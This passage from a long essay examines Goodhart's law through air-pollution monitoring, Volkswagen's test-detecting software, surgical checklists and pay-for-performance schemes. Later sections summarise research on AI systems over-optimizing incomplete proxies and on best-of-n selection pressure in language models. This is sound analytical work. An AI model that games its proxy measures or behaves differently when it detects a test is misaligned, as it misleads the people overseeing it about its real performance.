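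### Switched off, or in the wrong place

A continuous monitor can still be turned off when pollution is expected to be high. US regulators tolerate some missing data because instruments break. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, developed a way to detect strategic shutdowns by comparing when monitors shut down with the pollution alerts that local governments issue from their own forecasts. The timing of genuine breakdowns should be unrelated to those forecasts.

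Regulators can also remove the incentive. Zou told Resources, the magazine of an American environmental research institute, that the EPA did this in its Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide from power plants. If too many of a plant's readings are missing, the EPA fills the gaps with the plant's highest recent value, so a plant that switches off its monitor on a dirty day gains nothing and might look worse. The programme has very few missing readings.

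Problems with location are harder to fix. A monitor measures only the air around it, so a government can put it in a park, or a factory can open downwind of it. Officials can also clean the air just around the monitor. Chinese media have reported people spraying water in front of monitors, although Greenstone and colleagues think this may be less common than misreporting. Automatic transmission would not stop it, because the monitor would send the central government an accurate reading of air that is cleaner than the air people breathe. However, the Chinese system compares nearby stations and raises an alert when their readings disagree.

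Satellites cover the places between stations. Resources' *Satellites Can Supplement the Clean Air Act's Land-Based Air Monitoring Network* describes daily readings for each patch of one to three square kilometres across the United States. A mayor can't choose where a satellite measures. But satellites measure particles through the whole depth of the atmosphere, not just at street level, and their readings match ground readings better over months and large areas than on a single day in one neighbourhood. They are therefore good for judging whether a region's air has improved over a decade, but a poor guide to whether the air at a particular school is clean.

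### Timing, place and control

The Chinese and American cases separate two features that usually occur together: control over the readings and advance knowledge of when they are taken. China kept the same PM10 instruments and mainly changed who could alter or withhold a reading before the central government saw it. That change raised reported pollution by about a third of its true level. In the United States, Zou found a gap that could exist without anyone altering a reading, because the monitoring dates were public. These cases don't show that control always matters more than timing, since officials in the two countries faced different pressures.

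Volkswagen's software could recognize the test by its distinctive conditions, without a published date. Choosing cars at random for the same laboratory test would therefore not have caught it. Test conditions have to be close enough to ordinary use that designing a car to do well only in the test is impractical, or the measurement has to cover ordinary use itself, as Europe's fuel meters do.

Those meters have worked well so far, but carmakers have little reason to tamper with them because their CO2 targets still depend on the laboratory figure. The European Commission is due to assess a mechanism that would use the readings to adjust each carmaker's CO2 performance from 2030. If it is adopted, carmakers would gain from low readings on meters they build themselves, and drivers' own fuel records would become a much more important check.

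## Doing the procedure or recording it: surgical checklists

A nurse who takes part in a surgical safety checklist often also records whether the team completed it, and in some places the hospital must then publish the result. Recording their own team's work gives nurses a conflict of interest, similar to the one carmakers may one day have over their fuel meters.

People who ask whether surgical checklists work may be asking about a treatment or a measure. The checklist itself is a routine meant to make surgery safer. It is a treatment, like an antibiotic, so Goodhart's law, which is about measures, does not apply to it. The *completion rate* is the share of operations in which staff report using the checklist. It is a process measure, like a count of vaccine doses, and a hospital can raise it by using the checklist more or just by ticking more boxes. Deaths and complications after surgery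 are outcome measures, and a hospital can reduce them in many ways that don't involve a checklist.

### Nineteen items and three pauses

WHO published guidelines for safe surgery in 2008, and a team that included the surgeon Atul Gawande turned them into a list of 19 items. As Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) describe it in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, staff confirm the items aloud at three points:

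1. At *sign in*, before the anaesthetic, they check the patient's identity, the operation and the place on the body. They also check for allergies, breathing problems and a risk of heavy bleeding.
2. At *time out*, before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role. The surgeon describes the critical steps, and the team confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour.
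3. At *sign out*, before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that no sponge, needle or instrument is missing and that any specimen has the right label. The team then discusses the patient's recovery.

Some checklist items catch a particular mistake, such as a sponge left inside the patient. Others work less directly, such as introductions, which should make it easier for a nurse to speak up later if something looks wrong. The checklist can also change how a hospital works. Three of the hospitals that first tried it began giving antibiotics in the operating room, because delays were common when patients got them on the ward.

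### Eight hospitals, before and after

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before staff began using it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study took less than a year, so gradual progress in surgery is unlikely to explain such a large change. But the study had no comparison group, and staff may take more care when they know that researchers are counting complications, with or without a checklist.

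The researchers also recorded six safety steps, including timely antibiotics and a sponge count. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. At individual hospitals, though, this score was a poor guide to safety:

| Hospital | All six steps, before | All six steps, after | Complications, before | Complications, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 94.2% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
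| 2 | 3.6% | 55.3% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8% | 51.0% | 13.5% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1% | 63.7% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 18.1% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7% | 92.1% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 51.7% | 6.1% | 3.6% |

Hospital 5 cut complications by about three-quarters while its score stayed at zero, because its staff almost never documented the patient's airway. But they started giving antibiotics on time to 96% of patients instead of 30%, and surgical infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Hospital 2 raised its score by more than 50 points, but its complication rate changed too little to rule out chance. Each hospital had only a few hundred patients in each period, so some of this is noise. Still, the score tracked safety badly even though nobody had set a target for it.

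### A staggered start in Norway

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), used a stronger design. They introduced the checklist in five surgical specialties at two hospitals, one specialty at a time, in random order. If the hospitals had been getting safer for some other reason, the specialties still waiting for the checklist should have improved too.

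Complications followed 19.9% of operations before the checklist and 12.4% afterwards, or 11.5% when staff completed all three parts. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0% of patients, but only about 50 patients died in the study, so the difference could be due to chance. Operations took no longer than before, which suggests that staff gave up little other work to complete the checklist.

However, the mix of patients had changed. Orthopaedic surgery made up 33% of operations before the checklist and 55% of those with a completed one, and orthopaedic patients had far fewer complications than heart and chest patients. After adjusting for this and other differences, Haugen and colleagues still found that the odds of a complication were nearly twice as high without the checklist. They did not account for patients in the same specialty tending to have similar results, and with only five specialties this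 probably makes the finding look more certain than it is.

The figures also imply a complication rate of about 15%, well below 19.9%, in the 820 operations where staff skipped some or all of the checklist. Using part of the checklist may have helped, but some of the improvement could have had another cause. Even so, the trial is better evidence that the checklist prevents complications than a simple before-and-after comparison would be.

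### Near-perfect completion in Ontario

In July 2010 Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they completed the surgical checklist. Hospitals reported using it in 92% of operations from April to June that year, and the figure never fell below 98% afterwards. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before each of 101 hospitals adopted the checklist with three months after, covering more than 200,000 procedures in total. The risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

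Low starting risk explains little of why deaths fell so slightly in Ontario, even though about 60% of patients there had outpatient surgery. More than nine in ten of the deaths were among inpatients, whose risk of death before the checklist was 1.71%, slightly higher than in the eight-city study. Their risk fell only to 1.58% with the checklist. For emergency patients, it fell from 4.51% to 4.12%. Neither drop was statistically significant.

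The study may also have been too small, although Urbach and colleagues reject this explanation. They are right about large effects, because their 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which excludes anything like the halving seen in the eight cities but not a modest benefit. Judging by the width of that interval, a study of this size would detect a true fall of 20% about nine times in ten, but a true fall of 10% only about four times in ten. If the observed difference of 0.06 percentage points was real, the checklist prevented roughly 60 deaths every three months.

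The remaining explanations are that the checklist has little effect or that teams used it poorly. Suppose that proper use of a checklist prevents a share *e* of deaths, and that teams use it properly in a share *q* of operations, regardless of the patient's risk. Deaths then fall by *q* × *e*. Urbach and colleagues cite a pooled estimate of 43% for *e* from three earlier before-and-after studies. If that estimate is right, Ontario's apparent fall of about 9% implies proper use in only about 21% of operations. Deaths would fall by the same amount if every team properly used a checklist that prevents 9% of deaths. If *e* were 43%, even a 20% fall, the largest within the confidence interval, would mean proper use in less than half of operations.

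The early estimates of *e* may well have been too high, because hospitals that volunteer for research may be unusually keen and journals are more likely to publish successes. In the eight-city study, the death rate at the hospitals in rich countries fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, but this fall was not statistically significant on its own. Hospitals where staff already take most of the steps have less to gain from a checklist. But Ontario's results are evidence of a weak effect only if its reported completion rates were roughly accurate.

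### What the cameras recorded

Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted the hospitals' self-reported compliance rates. In an editorial published with the Ontario study and excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, he argued that the checklist's benefits depend on teams really using it. More than a third of the 101 hospitals had adopted a checklist only in April 2010, so a compliance rate of 92% for April to June seems surprisingly high.

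Nobody filmed Ontario's operations, but Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video of 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital with the patients' electronic records. The local checklist had 28 items, and a nurse ticked them off on a computer. The table shows the average share of items completed:

| Part of the checklist | In the records | On video |
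|---|---|---|
| Sign in | 80% | 40% |
| Time out | 95% | 47% |
| Sign out | 92% | 57% |
| Whole checklist | 89% | 47% |

Teams skipped sign out altogether in nine operations, but the records showed it as missing in only about three, so staff must have recorded at least six sign outs that did not happen. In 31 of the 45 operations, the records showed 12 of the 15 sign-in items as complete every time. Some of Nigeria's polio surveillance records were suspiciously tidy in a similar way.

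The observers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time. A nurse who silently checked the oxygen monitor got no credit, so staff probably took more safety steps than the observers counted in the video. But the checklist is also meant to make sure the whole team hears the information, and on average only 76% of the people in the room stopped what they were doing to listen. Staff had agreed to the filming, which, if it changed their behavior, probably made them more careful.

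In one operating room at one Danish hospital, the recorded completion rate was nearly twice the observed rate. A sample this narrow can't be used to estimate the true completion rate in Ontario. The comparison also covers only one period, so the records may have been just as inaccurate before anyone used them to judge the checklist.

A completion rate can mislead even if nobody ticks a false box. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* counted a checklist as used if the form was in the patient's chart, which gave a rate of 93%, but staff had filled in every item in only 22%. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (2026), an audit of a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found that staff had not filled in the checklist for 38% of emergency operations. A busy team can make the checks without writing them down, so a blank form may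 understate what was done.

Comparing patients with complete and incomplete checklists to test whether proper use matters can mislead, because a team trying to save a dying patient has the least time for a form. An incomplete checklist is therefore partly a sign that the patient was very ill. At a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues describe, staff fully completed the checklist in 39% of operations after it became mandatory, and the odds of death fell only for patients whose checklists were complete. Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection probably explains much of the difference.

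### South Carolina's volunteers

If many of Ontario's teams were completing the checklist only as a formality, it might do more good in hospitals that chose to adopt it. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) studied a voluntary programme in South Carolina. According to Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post surgical deaths*, the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013 in the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, and rose from 3.5% to 3.71% in the state's other 44 hospitals.

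The death rate at the 14 hospitals fell by 16%, and by about 21% relative to the others. This fits the idea that willing teams use the checklist better, but a hospital that completes a voluntary safety programme may well be improving in other ways. Alex Haynes, who worked on both this study and the eight-city one, acknowledged to HeraldNet that this study was not controlled and that other differences between the hospitals might account for the result. The contrast with Ontario therefore doesn't show whether better use of the checklist made the difference.

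### Whether checklists belong among the counterexamples

Ontario's completion rate passes the first two tests for a counterexample. Hospitals had to publish it, so their reputations were at stake, and it rose to almost 100%. It does not pass the third, because deaths and complications, the nearest thing to an independent measure of welfare, did not clearly improve. Staff may have recorded checks they had not made, or the checks they made may have prevented few deaths. In either case, a patient choosing between two Ontario hospitals would have learned almost nothing from their completion rates of 99% and 100%.

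Surgical deaths are a better measure because a hospital can't easily hide them, and Haugen and colleagues took their death counts from a public register. But in these studies deaths were mainly a count that researchers used to evaluate the checklist, and Ontario's policy put pressure on the completion rate. The deaths therefore fail the first test, and these studies can't show how reliable the count would be as a target. A hospital could meet such a target by turning away its sickest patients, for example.

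A ministry would also struggle to judge individual hospitals by their deaths. The median hospital in the Ontario study performed 654 procedures in the three months before it adopted the checklist. At the average risk, between four and five of those patients would die, too few to distinguish a safer hospital from a lucky one. No hospital in the study had a significant change in mortality. Checklist completion can be counted for every operation, which makes it attractive to managers for the same reason that robberies were more useful than murders at CompStat meetings.

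## Which kinds of Goodhart failure the successes avoided

Ontario's hospitals reported completing their checklists almost every time, but deaths did not clearly fall. Child mortality fell by more than half, and several kinds of evidence confirm the decline. The four variants of Goodhart's law help explain the difference. Nobody designed these cases to test the variants, so the verdicts in the table are judgements.

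| Measure | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial | Confidence in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child mortality, from surveys | Avoided over decades: the fall far exceeds survey error | Avoided so far: the worst-off countries are far from zero | Avoided: it counts deaths | Avoided: mothers gain nothing from a low figure | High, except for extremal |
| Airline accidents | Avoided over decades, not from year to year | Avoided: passengers also want zero crashes | Avoided: it counts crashes | Avoided: crashes are public | High |
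| Homicides in New York | Avoided over the long decline | Avoided so far: the count is well above zero | Mostly avoided: better surgery also lowers the count | Mostly avoided: medical examiners classify deaths | Moderate |
| Wild polio cases | Avoided over decades | Failed in Borno, at a count of zero | Avoided: it counts paralysed children | Mostly avoided: gene sequences reveal missed cases | High over decades, low near zero |
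| Outdoor air readings | Unclear | Unclear | Avoided: monitors record pollution from any source | Failed in China before automatic transmission, and in the US on unmonitored days | High for adversarial |
| Official DTP3 coverage | Probably minor beside systematic error | Unclear | Partly avoided: real doses protect children | Partly failed: about half the gain was real | Moderate: poor records also explain the gap |
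| Laboratory car tests | Avoided: the test is repeatable | Unclear | Partly failed: some preparation helps mainly in the test | Failed: carmakers knew the test in advance | High |
| Checklist completion in Ontario | Avoided: the sample is huge | Failed: nearly all hospitals reached the ceiling | Possibly failed: the checks may prevent few deaths | Possibly failed: staff recorded their own work | Low |

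Manheim and Garrabrant point out that people who exploit a proxy can do it through any of the other three variants. The columns therefore overlap, and a carmaker that tunes an engine for the test belongs in more than one.

### Large effects and random error

Every inexact measure is subject to some regressional Goodhart, so "avoided" here means that random error was too small to matter. Suppose a country's reported child mortality rate falls from 120 to 60 per 1,000, and each figure could be wrong by 10%. Even if both errors exaggerate the improvement, the true rate still fell from 108 to 66, or by 39%.

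A large effect does not help if the error isn't random. The laboratory test for cars gave repeatable results, but less than half of the official fall in CO2 emissions happened on the road.

Majka and El-Mhamdi work out what happens when the error depends on the goal. If both follow normal distributions, each extra point on the proxy comes, at high scores, with this many extra points of the goal:

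(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error, and c is the covariance between them, which is negative if the worst performers exaggerate most. When c is zero, this is the formula used earlier for exam scores. If a is 100, b is 225 and c is −120, the result is about −0.24, so higher reported scores go with worse true performance. This reversal can't happen if the goal varies more than the error, however the two are related. This condition is a more exact way of saying that effects should be large relative to noise.

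### When the error is occasionally enormous

Normal distributions almost never produce extreme values. Some other distributions have a *heavy tail*, which means very large values are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Wealth, unlike height, has a heavy tail.

Suppose 500 clinics each help 80 patients a month and another 500 each help 60. Clerical mistakes add 50 patients each to the records of ten clinics, five from each group. The correlation between the recorded and true figures is still about 0.9. If a ministry picks the 500 clinics with the highest recorded figures, they help 79.8 patients on average. If it picks only the top ten, it gets the ten with clerical mistakes, which help 70 on average, no better than clinics picked at random. If the errors had the same variance but followed a normal distribution, the top ten would almost certainly all be clinics that help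 80.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove general results of this kind. In their main model the proxy equals the goal plus an independent error, and people keep only the options that score highest on the proxy. A *power law* is a heavy-tailed distribution in which large values become rarer by a fixed factor each time the value doubles.

| Goal | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps improving |
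| Limited range | Exponential | The goal stops improving but does not fall (useless) |
| Limited range | Power law | The goal improves, then falls back to its average (harmful) |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The proxy becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Proxy and goal become negatively correlated (harmful) |

The harm in the third row occurs because, beyond some point, the highest scores mostly reflect huge errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how strictly to select when errors may have heavy tails. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, the limit is about the top half. At 0.99 it is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. But this limit can be far too cautious. In one of their examples, where goal and error both follow power laws, selection becomes harmful only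 at around the best one in four million.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reach similar results for training language models, and note that an upper limit on the score prevents the worst case. Barnett's death risk per flight has such a limit, because one crash cannot count for more than 1.

These theorems are hard to apply to institutions because most assume that the error is independent of the goal, an assumption that fails when poor performers have more to hide. If all ten clerical mistakes had happened at the worse clinics, the top ten would have helped only 60 patients on average, fewer than clinics picked at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that with this kind of dependence the goal can get worse without limit. Official vaccination figures showed some of this dependence, since Niger and Mali had low coverage and greatly exaggerated it.

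The theorems also describe a choice among options that already exist. Gavi paid governments to raise their coverage rather than picking the countries where it was highest, and the payments could create new errors. Finally, learning how often extreme errors occur requires checking many cases, and only 51 countries received the payments.

### Natural limits

Child deaths can't fall below zero, and a country that actually reached zero would have fully achieved the goal. This seems to protect the measure from extremal Goodhart, because there is no extreme at which fewer deaths would be bad.

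A measure's natural limit helps only if reaching it also means fully achieving the goal. Checklist completion has a limit of 100%, and Ontario's hospitals reached it without clearly making patients safer. Even when reaching the limit would achieve the goal, the reported value may be wrong, as it was when Nigeria counted zero polio cases.

Hiding a few cases distorts a measure more when it is close to its limit. If officials miss one child death per 1,000 births, the error is 1% when the true rate is 100 per 1,000, but 25% when it is 4. New Zealand's hospitals also gamed their waiting times more as they approached the target. Most of the successful measures have not been tested near their limits, so there is little evidence on extremal Goodhart. Airline accidents are the best exception, since the risk of death is already tiny and crashes remain just as visible.

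### Counting the outcome

Measuring an outcome avoids the mistake of acting on something that never affected the goal. But several steps lie between an outcome and the published number. Someone has to report an assault, an officer has to classify it, and an analyst has to add it to the total. Changing one of these steps, which Manheim and Garrabrant call *intermediary intervention*, can improve the number without affecting the goal. New York's count of recorded assaults measured an outcome, but it still seems to have drifted from the actual number of assaults, probably in this way.

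Counting the outcome also leaves open how people achieve it. The number of child deaths would fall to zero if nobody had children. Dividing by births rules out that solution, but there may be other unforeseen ones. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that this becomes dangerous when the optimizer is capable enough. The paper studies an AI system that knows its environment and chooses whichever policy scores best on a fixed measure of outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, making that measure safe would take an impractically large amount of information about what people value. But with the right limit on the system's capabilities, the same imperfect measure produces good results.

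A health ministry is a very weak optimizer by this standard. It chooses among a few familiar policies, such as vaccines and bed nets, most of which help children in obvious ways. Child mortality may have remained a good measure partly because nobody could search for a perverse way to reduce it, a reason that has little to do with the measure itself.

### Independent checks

An independent check limits gaming only if people lose something when it exposes them. Household surveys already existed when Gavi began paying for vaccinations, but Gavi paid according to official reports, so a government lost little if a survey contradicted its figures. WHO's reviews of falsified polio vaccination records also reportedly led to little action for years.

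People also have to be unable to prepare for the check, which is why California's laboratory test did not expose Volkswagen.

Of the four explanations, independent checks have the strongest evidence, because some of the comparisons come close to experiments, such as comparing readings from China's air monitors before and after a sudden switch to automatic transmission.

### Goods that the measure leaves out

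None of these conditions prevents displacement. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a proxy that omits some goods. Its example is a website's recommendation system, which affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

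The table follows one possible path, with invented starting values:

| Stage | Each measured good | Each omitted good | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End, if omitted goods can fall to 0 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| End, if omitted goods can't fall below 4 | 5.8 | 4 | 19.7 |

The system first uses spare resources and makes modest trades, which help. It then keeps trading away diversity and well-being until the total drops below where it started. If a rule keeps the omitted goods at 4 or above, the final result is almost as good as the best possible one.

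Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes total value below any given level, provided that some omitted good can fall far enough. The proof also requires a technical condition called *compactness*, which roughly means that any large enough change to the world is either infeasible or bad.

Neth argues that compactness is too weak because it doesn't show that optimization does harm when the omitted goods can't fall very far, as in the last row of the table. Neth also considers it too strong, since it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though proxies can clearly fail in such cases.

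Neth's replacement, *Actual Balance*, requires that some good the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that every achievable world with that good at its minimum is worse than today's. If both hold, maximizing the proxy completely must eventually leave people worse off than when they started. Actual Balance seems plausible for child mortality, since most people would rather keep today's health service than have one that saved more children but gave no care to anyone over five.

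Yet mortality among older children and young adults has also fallen a lot since 1990. This does not contradict the theorem, because real health services differ from the model in important ways:

- Resources were not fixed. Incomes and aid grew, and medicine improved.
- Many goods rose together, whereas the model has an optimizer that eventually gains only by taking resources from something else.
- Ministries did not optimize completely. They controlled only part of the budget, and voters, courts and other ministries protected much of the rest.

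Neth also notes that the results leave out strategic behavior, so they do not cover false records.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, in their model, total value can keep rising if people regularly revise the proxy to cover whichever goods matter most at the time, provided the optimizer doesn't waste resources or change the world too much between revisions. Neth objects that anyone able to do this would have to measure every good, and so would hardly need a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests stopping when things start getting worse, though people may notice late or misjudge the cause. Europe's new car test and Gavi's decision to drop its payment per child were revisions of the kind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, but both came after the old measures had drifted for years.

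### Which conditions are necessary

Together, the cases and the models suggest five conditions:

1. The improvement is large compared with random error.
2. The best possible value of the proxy is also the best possible value of the goal.
3. The actions that improve the number also improve the goal.
4. People can't improve the number more cheaply by gaming it than by serving the goal.
5. Something protects the important goods that the measure omits.

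The first condition is necessary for showing that the goal improved, but a goal can improve without anyone being able to show it. The second condition helps mainly near the limit. Counting an outcome is one way to meet the third condition, but England's four-hour target measured waiting times and still seems to have saved lives.

The fourth condition comes closest to being necessary for a measure under heavy pressure. Independent checks usually meet it, but publicity can be enough, as it was for the death count in the China Eastern crash. The University of Bonn (2023) also lists competitive markets among the things that can limit the damage when proxies fail. Competition probably helped with airline safety, since passengers can avoid an airline that crashes. It did much less for official fuel figures, because car buyers could not easily tell which manufacturers' figures were exaggerated.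 The fifth condition is necessary in the long run if Neth's assumptions hold, but no case here involved enough optimization to test it.

### Whether the list merely fits the cases

With eight measures and five conditions, one could explain almost any pattern of success and failure after the fact. The fourth condition is especially open to misuse, because whenever a measure fails, one can conclude that it must have been easy to game. How the cases were chosen also matters.

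Some of the list has support from outside these cases. In a 2018 paper, Manheim advised designers to look for a causal link between measure and goal, ask who could alter the data, and anticipate how people might game the measure. Manheim also recommended measures that give rapid feedback, but in these cases the slower ones generally did better. New York's weekly crime figures, for example, were easier to distort than child mortality surveys held every few years.

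Incentives matter, but researchers' predictions about where gaming will appear have often been wrong. Dolan and MacNeil wrongly expected governments to exaggerate coverage most for DTP3, and Tenbensel and colleagues were wrong about which New Zealand hospitals would game the most.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends validating a proxy under the pressure it will face, since a correlation seen beforehand is only limited evidence. These conditions should be tested the same way. Europe's fuel meters may provide a test if the EU starts using their readings to judge carmakers. If the fourth condition is right, and nobody outside the industry checks the meters, their readings should then start to fall relative to drivers' own records.

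## Selection bias and weak pressure

Europe's fuel meters would be a fair test because nobody knows yet how their readings will turn out. By contrast, people cite child mortality and airline accidents in arguments about Goodhart's law because both are already famous successes. This invites two objections. One concerns selection:

1. People picked these measures as examples because they had turned out well.
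2. Anyone could find a few such examples even if almost every target went bad.
3. The examples therefore reveal little about how often targets go bad.

The other accepts that the measures tracked their goals but blames weak pressure:

1. Goodhart's law predicts failure only when people push hard enough on a measure.
2. Nobody pushed hard enough on these measures.
3. Their survival is therefore consistent with the law.

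### A hundred invented targets

Suppose governments set 100 targets and all 100 reported figures improve. The goal improves too in 30 cases, but not in the other 70. Outsiders have checked only 40 of the figures, mostly ones that already looked suspicious:

| | Goal improved | Goal did not improve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Never checked | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

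A writer looking for success stories without requiring an independent check can choose from 70 apparent successes, 40 of which are undetected failures. Requiring a check leaves only the ten confirmed successes, which removes the false ones but doesn't show how common success is. The writer could make a persuasive chapter from five of those ten, or from five of the 30 exposed failures, and could have done either just as easily if 70 of the targets had succeeded instead of 30.

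Checking 20 of the 100 targets at random would usually find between three and nine successes, which gives an imprecise but unbiased estimate of the success rate.

Selection bias is therefore a strong objection to claims about how often targets work. It is a weaker objection to comparisons between measures under the same pressure, such as murders and robberies in New York. Both measures come from the same city, so the choice of city can't easily explain why one stayed more reliable than the other. A writer might still have picked the pair for its neat contrast.

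### Famous failures

Lists of failures are also subject to selection bias. Manheim credits metrics with improvements in medicine and public safety, and thinks their growing popularity helped to produce the "highly publicized failures" that followed. Successful targets rarely make good stories, but writers still repeat the one about people breeding cobras to collect a bounty, even though it may never have happened.

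Retelling can also exaggerate a failure. A University of Oxford news item, *Professor Christopher Hoods research on results targets cited*, credits Bevan and Hood with finding that managing by targets "always creates gaming", but the studies they cited found gaming in 7% to 33% of the organizations examined.

Li and Evans (2022), in *Incentivizing performance in health care*, compiled 48 unintended consequences of performance management from 41 papers and interviews with 147 people involved in cancer and kidney care in Ontario. They searched for papers containing a phrase such as "unintended consequences" or "perverse effects", and excluded those that barely discussed the subject. This method suited their aim of cataloguing what can go wrong, but it can't show how often these problems occur.

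Li and Evans also cite a figure that covers both the successes and the failures of an Ontario agency. Of the cancer-care indicators the agency had prioritized over 15 years, 89% showed sustained improvement. But an indicator can improve without progress toward its goal, as Ontario's surgical checklists suggest.

### What systematic reviews looked for

A systematic review avoids hand-picking by fixing its search rules in advance and including every study that meets them. Several such reviews cover payment for performance in health care, which means paying doctors or hospitals more for doing well on quality measures.

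Van Herck, De Smedt and colleagues (2010), in *Systematic review*, found 128 evaluations of pay-for-performance in health care, nearly all from the United States and Britain. The payments typically improved measured quality by about 5%, but the effect varied a lot. Only three studies reported a negative effect, each on a single target, and in those cases quality still improved, but by less than it did without the payments.

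However, only three of the 128 studies measured gaming specifically. They found little of it. In one, doctors had wrongly excluded 0.87% of patients from the figures. Three studies are too few to establish that gaming is rare across all these programmes. Evidence on displacement was also thin. Of the 39 studies that reported the size of a clinical effect, only five also looked at unrewarded care.

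Other searches found similar gaps. An earlier review had found only four studies of financial incentives that addressed unintended consequences, and *Reports of unintended consequences of financial incentives to improve management of hypertension* found only eight more. *Paying for performance to improve the delivery of healthcare services*, which covers 59 studies from low- and middle-income countries, concludes that the payments may help services they don't target, but rates most of this evidence as low-certainty.

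A review can also share the weaknesses of the studies it includes. *History Bias, Study Design, and the Unfulfilled Promise of Pay-for-Performance Policies* discusses a 2012 review of pay-for-performance by Houle and colleagues. In that review, studies that only compared care before and after the payments tended to find improvement. Overall, the review found little evidence of better care, and some of its studies suggested that the payments discouraged doctors from treating the sickest patients.

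Researchers who do look for gaming get mixed results. *Fifteen years with patient choice and free establishment in Swedish primary healthcare* describes two Swedish studies. One found that more patients were recorded with blood pressure just below the target after a region began paying clinics for good diabetes care, but not in a region without the payments. The other looked at payments for choosing narrow-spectrum antibiotics, which kill fewer kinds of bacteria, when treating children. Doctors could have raised the narrow-spectrum share by prescribing more antibiotics overall, but the researchers found no sign that they had. *An Exploration of the Unintended Consequences of Performance-Based Financing*, a study of six clinics in Burkina Faso, found that staff spent considerable time falsifying registers.

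Measured quality usually rises a little under these payments. For most programmes, though, nobody has tested whether the gain was real, so they belong in the "never checked" row of the invented table.

### How hard people pushed

Assessing the weak-pressure objection requires a way to judge pressure. Pressure depends on the size of the reward or penalty, how many people face it, how many years it lasts, and how many options people can search through for a better score. With more people and more years, somebody is more likely to discover a trick that others copy.

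Van Herck and colleagues found no clear relationship between the size of a payment and its effect. In the United States, a doctor may deal with several insurers that each run a different payment scheme, which weakens the influence of any one payment.

| Measure | Reward or penalty | Who faced it | Period | Ways to improve the number | Tracked the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline accidents | Ruin for an airline, death for a pilot | Airlines, manufacturers and regulators | Decades | Many, mostly genuine | Yes |
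| Murders in New York | Commanders could lose their posts | Precinct commanders | From 1994 | Few ways to hide a murder | Mostly |
| Child mortality | Reputation and aid | Governments | 2000 to 2015 | A few familiar programmes | Yes |
| DTP3 coverage | $20 per additional child | 51 governments | From the early 2000s | More vaccinations or more entries in a register | Partly |
| Checklist completion in Ontario | Publicity | Hospitals | From 2010 | Using the checklist or ticking boxes | Not clearly |

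The objection is strongest against child mortality, because governments faced no direct penalty and had few options. It is weak against airline accidents. Weak pressure also doesn't guarantee success, since Ontario's hospitals faced only publicity. *Mixed-method evaluation of interactive provider dashboards for comparison of outpatient antibiotic prescribing* studied seven walk-in clinics that mainly showed staff how their prescribing compared with their colleagues'. Some staff responded by changing the diagnosis codes they entered, and one said that was all they had changed.

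### Best-of-n selection

Machine-learning researchers have a precise way to measure pressure from searching among options. In *best-of-n selection*, someone generates *n* options at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used it to choose among a language model's answers. Its strength is

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The logarithm is natural, so the strength is measured in *nats*. The formula gives the KL divergence, which measures how far selection changes the odds of getting each option. In the derivation, each possible option has a rank *q*, from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best. If there are no ties, selection multiplies the chance of getting an option at rank *q* by *nq*^(*n*−1). The strength is the average logarithm of this multiplier among the winners, which is log *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of log *q*. That average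 is −1/*n*, so the strength is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

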